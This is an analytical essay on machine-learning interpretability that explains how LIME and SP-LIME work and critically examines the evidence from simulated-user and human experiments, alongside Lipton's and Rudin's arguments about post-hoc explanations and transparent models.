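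In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) discussed the evidence for claims about interpretability. They defined interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Like Lipton, they found little agreement on the concept, and thought that researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it.

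Doshi-Velez and Kim also explain when interpretability is unnecessary. Postal services can sort letters by machine-read codes without it because mistakes have no serious consequences. Mistakes by aircraft collision-avoidance systems can be very serious, but engineers have studied and tested these systems enough to trust them. Explanations become necessary when people can't fully specify the problem. For example, designers might build a medical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will actually take the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Analysts can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't quantify a goal that the designers left out.

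They then propose three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people doing a simpler task | Participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Researchers show that a model uses fewer features than its rivals |

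Application-grounded tests are the most expensive and give the strongest evidence. Functionally-grounded tests cost the least, but they are useful as evidence only if earlier experiments with people have shown, for instance, that models with fewer features are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore argue that the claim should match the evaluation. A researcher who says that her explanations help doctors needs to test them on doctors, or at least on people doing a closely related task.

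Researchers have adopted the three levels and use them to classify earlier work. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, cites an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues as a good example of human-grounded evaluation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that researchers who explain language-processing models rarely ran application-grounded tests, because each takes a long time and applies to only one use.

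Doshi-Velez and Kim designed human-grounded tests to measure the quality of an explanation whether or not the prediction it accompanies is correct. This limits the tests' use for questions of trust, because a participant who can predict the model's output every time gets a perfect score even if she would accept all the model's mistakes.

### Misleading explanations and Rudin's alternative

Lipton also concludes that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers design them to satisfy users. Developers may then produce plausible falsehoods, deliberately or not. He compares this with college admissions and hiring, where journalists and social scientists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" can disguise discrimination by race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, later found that misleading explanations could greatly increase people's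 trust in a model most would have rejected if they had seen how it worked.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further than Lipton and argues that developers should build transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her reasons is the dilemma that Afroogh and colleagues later repeated, that an explanation which matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, she says, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Taken literally, this argument is too strong, since it would also rule out any classifier that is 90% accurate. The more serious problem is that users can't tell which explanations are wrong.

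Rudin also objects that an explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal record whether a defendant will be arrested again. In American data both are correlated with race, so someone could build a fairly accurate imitation of the model that uses race instead. Anyone who took the imitation as an explanation would conclude that the model predicts a man's arrest because he is black, although the model never used his race. An explanation can also leave out race when the model does use it.

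Explanations can also contain too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog. One highlights the parts of the image that count towards "Siberian husky", and the other highlights those that count towards "transverse flute", but the maps look almost the same. A user who saw only the husky map might take it as evidence that the network had recognised the dog.

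Her main example of an alternative concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a set of three rules was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
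- of any age with more than three prior offences.

In all other cases they predict no arrest. A judge can check this prediction in seconds, and can object to the use of sex if she thinks it unfair. She can also see what the rules leave out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know that. A judge who did know would have a specific reason to depart from the score in some cases, and calibrated trust requires this kind of knowledge.

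Rudin and Lipton differ most over his remaining conclusion, that transparency can conflict with other aims. Lipton fears that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might hold back improvements in health care. He advises developers not to give up predictive power merely because an institution is prejudiced against new methods. Rudin calls it a myth that transparency necessarily reduces accuracy. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by using the results to find and correct errors and false assumptions in the data.

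The pneumonia results from 2015 fit Rudin's view, while those from the 1990s fit Lipton's. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. She also writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. She has worked on many such problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, but this is one researcher's experience, and she specialises in transparent models.

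Rudin acknowledges that finding the best small set of rules can be a very hard computational problem, and that someone who knows the field must help decide what a readable model should look like. She adds that companies have little reason to sell a model simple enough for customers to copy. She therefore suggests a law against using opaque models for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

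Either law would require someone to decide which models are interpretable. Rudin agrees with Lipton that no single definition can cover every field, so regulators would need one for bail, another for credit, and so on. Transparency also doesn't solve the problem with flu vaccination, because a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from the positive weight even though it is exactly what the model uses.

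### Whether researchers now define their terms

Ten years after Lipton's paper, researchers still do not agree on the vocabulary. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, writes that some authors distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others treat them as synonyms. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with 15 people from industry and universities, seven thought the words interchangeable. Ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, which is close to what Lipton calls transparency. Afroogh and colleagues, who offer only provisional definitions, add that researchers also disagree about whom explanations are for and how to measure their success.

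*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to work on foundations before inventing more methods, finds no consensus even on what an explanation is. It reports a survey in which 34 researchers named 40 methods of six types. A field can have many methods and still be clear about their purposes, so the paper's complaint about feature attributions is stronger. These scores for how much each part of an input counted are among the most common explanations, but they have no agreed formal definition. Counterfactual explanations have a clearer definition. They identify the smallest change to an input that would change the prediction, such as how much less debt an applicant would have needed to get a loan, and anyone can check whether the answer is right.

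Lipton thought "interpretability" stood for several ideas. Rather than asking everyone to share one definition, he wanted each author to state which idea they meant. Some papers now do this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI that analyses tissue samples, defines seven terms and gives each a question to answer, an example from pathology and a criterion for evaluation. It takes its distinction between interpretability and explainability partly from Lipton.

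## How LIME explains a prediction, and its tests on simulated users

Lipton wanted researchers who offer post-hoc explanations to state what the explanations are for and to show that they work. Ribeiro and colleagues did both for their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They designed it to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a model, and tested it first on simulated users (programs that follow fixed rules) and then on people. Its explanations are "local" in Lipton's sense. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so the same program can explain a neural network or a decision tree.

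### The procedure

LIME explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, these are the distinct words. In a photograph, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make several thousand variants of the input by removing parts at random. Removing a word deletes every occurrence of it, and removing a superpixel turns it grey.
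3. Run the model on each variant and record its score, usually the probability of the class in question.
4. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few parts to these scores, so that close variants count most. Its weights are the explanation.

LIME can explain a text classifier's prediction in words even when the classifier uses features that nobody could read, such as the long lists of numbers that represent words in many language models. This is possible because LIME only tests how the output changes when words are missing. For tables of data, such as patient records, LIME can replace a value with one drawn from a suitable distribution, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants.

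Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model and g is a candidate explanation from a set G of simple models, such as linear models or small decision trees. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω. The formula includes both because a more complex explanation may match the model better but is harder to read.

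For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the variants:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Each variant appears in two forms. The model reads z, the actual text or image, while g reads z′, a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are present. The weight for closeness is an exponential kernel,

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the variant and the original. The weight is 1 for the original and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A smaller σ, the kernel width, makes it fall faster. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and ordinary straight-line distance for images.

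LIME sets Ω to zero for explanations with at most K words and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. In 2016, a laptop using 5,000 variants took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

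### A worked example

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". The classifier's held-out accuracy was 94%, but LIME's explanation of its prediction for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

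Suppose, as an invented example, that a post contains only "Posting", "Host" and "God", and that the classifier gives these scores for atheism:

| Variant | Score | Weight for closeness |
|---|---|---|
| All three words | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Without "Posting" | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Without "Host" | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Without "God" | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The last column uses the default settings of LIME's software, which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes in detail. The weight would be 0.24 with two of the three words missing, and about 0.0003 with all three missing.

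Removing "Posting" lowers the score by 0.50, removing "Host" by 0.10 and removing "God" by 0.05. A linear model that matches all four scores is therefore

g(z′) = 0.30 + 0.50 × Posting + 0.10 × Host + 0.05 × God,

where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A reader who knows that headers have nothing to do with atheism can subtract the weights of "Posting" and "Host". That leaves 0.35, which is below one half, so without the header words the classifier would probably have answered "Christianity". She has good reason not to trust this prediction.

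The formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print for g has no constant, although the software includes one. Without a constant, the score would have to be zero when all the words are missing, and the words would have to account for the 0.30 as well. Fitting the same four scores this way, with each counting equally, gives weights of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.18. "Host" would seem more than twice as influential as it is.

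### Words that matter only together

The example works out neatly because the effects of the words add up. In many classifiers they don't. Suppose that a post contains only "Posting" and "Host". Classifier A gives a score of 0.90 if both words are present and 0.10 otherwise. Classifier B gives 0.90 if at least one of them is present and 0.10 otherwise. If all the variants count equally, the best linear fits are as follows:

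| Words present | A's score | Linear fit to A | B's score | Linear fit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Both fits give each word a weight of 0.40 and differ only in the constant. Deleting "Host" would lower A's score to 0.10 and leave B's at 0.90, but a user who looks only at the word weights can't tell the two classifiers apart.

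A narrower kernel changes the result. If it includes only variants with at most one missing word, each word gets a weight of 0.80 in the explanation of A and zero in the explanation of B. The explanation of B would then leave out both words that B uses.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that when a model outputs 1 if a certain set of words is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives large weights to the words in the set and small weights to all others. With a wide kernel and a long text, their formula gives a weight of 1 to a word that decides the output alone, about 0.5 to each of two words that the model needs together, and about 0.3 to each of three. So LIME should find the right words for simple models, given enough variants, but its weights don't show how the words combine.

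Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also point out that explanations based on which parts of an input are present or absent can't express every reason for a prediction. For example, if a model classifies photographs as "retro" because they have a sepia tone, no set of superpixels will explain why.

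They suggest estimating how well each explanation fits the variants and showing this to the user. A common measure is R², which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses to define an explanation's fidelity. It is 1 for a perfect fit and negative if the explanation predicts the model's scores worse than a constant would. Showing users the fit partly answers Rudin's complaint that they can't tell which explanations are wrong. But the fits to classifiers A and B both have an R² of 0.67, from which a user could tell that something was missing, though not what it was.

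### Choosing which examples to show

One explanation shows little about a model as a whole, and people don't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore developed SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which selects a small number B of inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features.

SP-LIME first explains every input in a collection and puts the results in a matrix W with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature is the square root of the sum of its column:

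I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij).

A word with a weight of 1 in four explanations has an importance of 2, and one with a weight of 1 in a single explanation has an importance of 1. The coverage of a selection is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of its explanations. Each feature counts only once, so showing the user the same words again does not increase coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix of five documents and five words, f1 to f5. The word f2 has the highest importance because it appears in the most explanations. Once the user has seen the explanation of document 2, which contains f2 and f3, document 3 would add no new words. Document 5 would add two, f4 and f5. SP-LIME therefore picks documents 2 and 5, which together cover every word except f1.

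Finding the best selection is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds documents one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases coverage most. For this kind of coverage function, this method provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

The method is suited to finding flaws that affect many predictions. The patient ID that predicted cancer, for instance, would probably have high importance and appear early. A spurious signal that affects only a few patients could be left out like f1, even if it made the model's predictions for them badly wrong.

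### Tests on simulated users

For the tests, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews. They had 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and used 1,600 from each set for training and 400 for testing. They compared LIME with three other ways to choose up to ten words as an explanation:

- Parzen fits one smooth approximation to the whole classifier and scores each word by how steeply the approximation changes at the input.
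- Greedy removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or ten words are gone.
- Random picks words by chance.

To measure faithfulness, they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree that each used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words affected each prediction. They then counted how many of those words each explanation included. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of them on average, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. Greedy did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged, as with classifier B.

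The test supports a narrower claim than Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that LIME's explanations are faithful. It measures whether the right words appear, but not whether their weights are correct or how many irrelevant words appear with them. If a tree used three words for some review, a list of those three and seven irrelevant ones would get a perfect score. Both classifiers were also simple enough to read, while LIME is meant to explain models that are too complex for that.

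A second test concerned trust in single predictions. The researchers declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, as if they were message headers or leaked data. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME or Parzen, the user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words, as the reader did with "Posting" and "Host", and rejected the prediction if that changed the predicted class. Greedy and random explanations have no weights to subtract, so the user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

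The score was F1, which combines two shares: how many of the predictions that the user trusted were trustworthy, and how many of the trustworthy ones it trusted. It is their harmonic mean, so a high score requires both to be high. These are the averages over 100 runs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reviews and classifier | LIME | Parzen | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 96.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
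| Books, nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 14.8 |
| Books, random forest | 96.2 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| Books, support vector machine | 96.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 14.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 96.6 | 87.0 | 52.4 | 14.2 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 14.3 |
| DVDs, random forest | 96.1 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 95.6 | 87.3 | 55.1 | 14.4 |

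LIME had the highest score for every classifier, but its large leads over the greedy and random explanations are partly due to the stricter rule applied to those two. About 94% of sets of ten randomly chosen words contain at least one untrustworthy word, so a user who rejects a prediction for a single such word will reject nearly everything. The comparison with Parzen is fairer because both methods were judged by the same rule. LIME's lead over Parzen ranges from about two points for the random forests to almost 13 for logistic regression on books.

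The table also lacks a useful baseline, a user who trusts every prediction. If, say, 80% of the predictions were trustworthy, that user would score 89 without reading any explanations.

More important for calibrated trust, this test counts a prediction as "trustworthy" if it doesn't depend on the forbidden features, whether or not it is correct. If a classifier misjudges a sarcastic review using only legitimate words, the test still counts the simulated user as right to trust that prediction. The test therefore measures neither overreliance nor underreliance.

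The remaining simulation tested choosing between models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both, so the signal was spurious. They then trained random forests of 30 trees until they had pairs whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%, but whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1%, too little to show which forest was better.

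The simulated user looked at B explanations from each forest and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them. It then counted how many validation predictions depended on the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, it picked the better forest more often with LIME than with greedy explanations, however the examples were selected. SP-LIME did best, and its advantage over randomly chosen examples was greatest when the user saw only a few examples. Parzen did only slightly better than chance.

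Here the better choice was the more accurate model, so the result is directly relevant to trust in a model. But in both tests the simulated user recognises every bad feature in the explanation, never objects to a good one, and correctly calculates what the prediction would have been without the bad ones. Real readers may not know that "Host" comes from a header, or may object to a weight that is correct, like the positive one for flu vaccination. The simulated user also can't accept more predictions because an explanation impressed it. The tests support the claim that LIME's explanations contain the information people need, but experiments with people were needed to find out whether they use it that way.

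### Stability and faithfulness in later tests

LIME draws new variants at random on each run, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected LIME to be fairly robust to chance in the choice of variants, because distant variants count for little. *S-LIME* (2021) reports an experiment that ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest of 500 trees. Each run used 1,000 variants and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

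For images, the weights meant to make LIME stable contributed to its instability. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 most important superpixels from each run. Even with more than 2,000 variants, the average Jaccard index was about 0.4 at the default kernel width. This index is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either, so at 0.4, two lists of 20 would share 11 or 12. R² was close to zero, so the linear models reproduced almost none of the variation in the network's scores.

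Tan and colleagues trace this to the kernel. With 20 superpixels, a typical variant has ten greyed out and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A variant with one grey superpixel gets about 10⁻⁷, but only two in 100,000 random variants have so few. The variants therefore have almost no effect on the fitted model, and a penalty in the software pulls all its coefficients towards zero. LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues removed the closeness weights.

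Text is less vulnerable to this. Cosine distance can't exceed 1, so at the default width no weight falls below about 0.0003. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that the penalty hardly matters when LIME uses 5,000 variants of a text with a few dozen distinct words. However, they found that in one review the word "came" counted against the prediction with a narrow kernel and in favour of it with the default one, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

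Even a stable explanation may be unfaithful. To test this on opaque models, He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, planted a reason for the prediction by training image networks to give a certain answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. They then checked whether explanations highlighted the square more as the networks learned to rely on it. They combined this with two similar tests to compare ten explanation methods. On the most complex set of images, LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, performed worst. On text and program code, methods that treat the model as a black box generally did worse than methods that use its internal calculations. However, LIME was among the best methods in one test with a different planted pattern.

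He and colleagues planted patterns because the usual test can mislead. In that test, researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. For one fragment of program code, deleting the 20% of words that a saliency map ranked highest lowered the score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. This is probably because networks respond erratically to inputs with parts deleted, which are unlike anything in their training data. LIME has the same problem because it relies entirely on a model's outputs for such inputs.

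Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *LIME-LLM* that deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", which a classifier trained on natural sentences may not handle reliably. They had a language model fill the gaps with fluent text instead, and compared the results with standard LIME on 150 texts. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking the words that human annotators had marked as important above the other words. The new method's AUC was 34% higher than LIME's for sentiment, 87% higher for hate speech and 135% higher for ungrammatical sentences. On sentiment it scored 0.681, which implies about 0.51 for LIME, hardly better than chance.

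This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. If a classifier relies on "Posting", a faithful explanation will list "Posting", but that will count as an error if the annotators marked only sensible words. Mihaila and colleagues also tested only texts that the classifier got right, so their results can't show whether either method helps people notice wrong predictions.

LIME also did worse than two alternatives on tables of data about diabetes and wine in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), where its explanations matched the model less closely and varied more. But like *GLIME* and *LIME-LLM*, that paper proposes a replacement for LIME, so its writers had an interest in finding LIME's weaknesses. Knab and colleagues sort LIME's known problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and warn that fixing one can make another worse. For instance, drawing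 more variants can make explanations steadier but slower to produce.

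## Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's three experiments with people

Simulated users can't show how real people would respond to LIME's explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues also ran three experiments with people. In the first, crowd workers chose between two text classifiers, and in the second, they tried to repair one of them. In the third, machine-learning researchers judged a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves.

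### The newsgroup posts and the web pages

The text experiments used the classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity that relied on header words such as "Posting". It was a support vector machine that scored a new post by its similarity to certain training posts, so it had no list of word weights to read. The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a long-standing benchmark.

The classifier got 94.0% of held-out posts right, partly because these had the same headers as the training posts. *LIME*, an online introduction to the method, reports that almost 20% of the held-out posts contain the word "Posting", and that only two of these are in the Christianity class. The classifier could therefore get nearly all of these posts right from that word alone.

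Deleting the headers does not solve the problem, because the classifier then picks up the names of frequent posters. In a 2016 Data Skeptic podcast interview, *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro said that the name Keith appeared in 12% of the atheism posts and that nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group.

Ordinary web pages about religion have no newsgroup headers and are unlikely to mention Keith. To estimate how the classifier would perform in real use, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class from DMOZ, a website directory, and from hand-compiled lists. They also trained a cleaned classifier after using search patterns to remove many of the headers and names from the training posts.

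| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% | 36.7 points |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% | 19.6 points |

Guessing would get half of the web pages right, so the original classifier was only slightly better than guessing. Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would still have chosen it. The cleaned classifier's held-out accuracy was also almost 20 points higher than its accuracy on the web pages. It may have kept some spurious signals, but web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in style and vocabulary, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

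### Choosing the better classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit people who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. For each of six documents, participants saw explanations of the two classifiers' predictions side by side. Each explanation contained up to six words. The researchers randomised the position of the classifiers and the order of the documents. Participants then said which classifier they thought would perform better in the real world, and why.

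Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that participants knew the classifiers were meant for web pages. He also said the two classifiers usually made the same prediction for different reasons.

The experiment had four conditions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one. The documents were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's procedure, which tries to cover as many important words as possible. With LIME explanations and SP-LIME's selection, 89% of participants chose the cleaned classifier. Participants made many more wrong choices when the documents were random. LIME did better than the greedy method with both kinds of selection, but participants did well in all four conditions.

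When 89 of 100 people answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%, so luck can't explain the result. It is also possible to estimate what the choice was worth. If each participant's preferred classifier went into use, average accuracy on the web pages would be

0.89 × 69.0% + 0.11 × 57.3% = 67.7%.

Tossing a coin between the classifiers would give about 63%, and going by held-out accuracy would give 57.3%.

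No group saw the documents and predictions without explanations. This probably matters little for the main result, because the classifiers mostly agreed and people without explanations would have had almost no basis for choosing between them. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, in which people looked at many mistakes on the 20 Newsgroups data and still did not notice its serious problems. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had also missed these problems and published classifiers for this task without realising that their classifiers would not work elsewhere.

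The experiment would have been more informative with a group that saw the accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that held-out accuracy would have led to the wrong choice, but they don't describe any participants who saw it. A developer choosing between two classifiers normally knows both scores. We don't know whether people who saw scores of 94.0% and 88.6% would have rejected the higher-scoring classifier because of a few odd words in its explanations.

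Most participants said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words, although a few were confused and chose for arbitrary reasons. Choosing this way works well when the flaw is that a classifier relies on words like "Posting" and "Host". Even the greedy explanations, which had done worse than LIME's in the simulated tests, were good enough to reveal this flaw.

But a feature can look wrong and still be useful. Ribeiro mentions that "god" with a small g is more common in atheism posts than in Christian ones. This is a real difference in how people write, but a reader who sees "god" listed as evidence for atheism might think the classifier is broken.

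Participants also had to pick one of the two classifiers. The cleaned one misclassified 31% of the web pages, so a sensible person might have rejected both.

### Removing words

In the word-removal experiment, other Mechanical Turk workers tried to improve the original classifier. Each worker saw ten documents, with an explanation of ten words for each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. At a conference that year, Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated a similar interface in which clicking a word struck it out in red.

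Ten people first marked words to delete, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each person without those words. They showed each classifier to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and then showed each of the 50 to another five, which produced 250. Three people had therefore contributed deletions to each final classifier. The participants did not know that the web pages existed and could judge the words only by their meaning.

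Average accuracy on the web pages rose from about 57% to "72% or something", as Ribeiro remembered it in the interview. That was better than the 69.0% of the version he had cleaned himself. Documents selected by SP-LIME led to better classifiers than random ones did. If the first person in a sequence chose words badly, later people made up for it, and the classifiers' accuracies grew closer from round to round.

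A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. At that rate, the 310 sessions needed to produce all three generations would take more than 18 hours. A developer would need only one sequence of three people, and on average it would help, but she would need data like the web pages to check that it had.

Participants removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds with SP-LIME and 157 with random documents. Ten documents with ten words each can show at most 100 different words, or 300 in three rounds, so people using SP-LIME deleted at least two-thirds of the words they saw. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 174 of the 200 words were each selected by at least half of the users, and 68 by all of them. They conclude that people were converging on similar, correct models, but people who delete most of the words they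 see will often agree, whatever their reasons.

A useful control would have been to delete the same number of influential words automatically. Without it, the experiment can't rule out that automatic deletion would have raised accuracy on the web pages just as much, in which case the participants' judgement added nothing. Automatic deletion would probably have done worse, since it would also have removed useful words such as "Christianity". The same control would help to explain the advantage of SP-LIME, which may have come partly from the larger number of deletions.

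Participants also knew from the task that something was wrong, because they were asked to mark words for removal. Nobody received a classifier that needed no repair, so we can't tell how many good words people would have removed from one. And a person can mark words without deciding whether to trust the classifier. The experiment is better evidence that LIME helps people debug a model than that it helps them trust it the right amount.

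### Husky or wolf

The example of wolves in snow comes from the third experiment, which tested whether people would notice a spurious signal. In the interview, Ribeiro told an old story about such a signal, though he could not vouch for it. A military classifier recognised camouflaged tanks perfectly, even in validation data, and then failed completely in use. In the story, the photographs with tanks had been taken at one time of day and those without tanks at another.

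Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a logistic regression classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. It used features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

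The 27 participants were graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the algorithm misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Participants said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the most influential patches and greyed out the rest, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

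| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, even the participants who mentioned snow had other theories too. Ribeiro recalled suggestions about the wolf's eyes and the husky's nose. Afterwards, participants were much more certain that snow was the deciding feature. At least one of the 27 must have mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier, because 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

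Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. This might be a serious problem for the result about trust, but not for the one about snow. They published only totals, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds in each direction. A sign test gives the probability of changes at least as one-sided as those observed if a fair coin decided the direction of each. If seven people lost trust and nobody gained it, the probability is 0.016. If all ten who trusted the classifier changed their minds, and three others came to trust it, the probability is 0.09, which most researchers would not count as significant. For the answers about snow, it is below 0.003 for every pattern consistent with the totals.

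Seventeen of the 27 distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. They had just seen it make two mistakes, both on photographs where the animal did not have its usual background, which was a strong hint. The researchers chose the photographs themselves because they had not yet worked out how SP-LIME should select images. With ten typical photographs, more people might have trusted the classifier at first, and the explanations might have changed more minds.

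### General suspicion

The husky experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. People who look at ten photographs a second time have another chance to notice the snow. When an experimenter shows them something new and repeats her questions, they may also guess that she expects a different answer. Researchers who have heard stories like the one about the tanks would be especially likely to guess what that answer is.

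This objection is stronger for the drop in trust than for the rise in the number of people who mentioned snow. General suspicion could make people stop trusting the classifier, but it could not help them identify which feature to blame. A second look might explain why some of the 13 additional people mentioned snow, but probably not all of them.

The experiment also lacked a good classifier for comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that two groups of 27 people judge both the snow classifier and one that really recognises the animals:

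| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, trust in the snow classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Group A, trust in the good classifier | 15 | 24 |
| Group B, trust in the snow classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Group B, trust in the good classifier | 15 | 4 |

Explanations helped people in group A tell the classifiers apart but made people in group B distrust both, so only group A's trust became better calibrated. An experiment with only the snow classifier would have had the same result for both groups.

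Ribeiro acknowledged this limit when he told Data Skeptic that he and his colleagues had not measured trust by itself. They had set up models they knew were untrustworthy and checked whether people could tell. He thought it would be much harder to measure whether people trust a model that deserves trust, and could suggest only observing whether they use or pay for it.

The choice between newsgroup classifiers is less open to this objection, because general suspicion would not lead anyone to prefer the cleaned classifier. But that experiment measured only which classifier people preferred, so they might still have trusted both too much or too little.

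### Flaws that are easy to name

People in these experiments had knowledge that the classifier lacked, since anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. Both flaws also suited LIME, which could show them as words or patches of an image.

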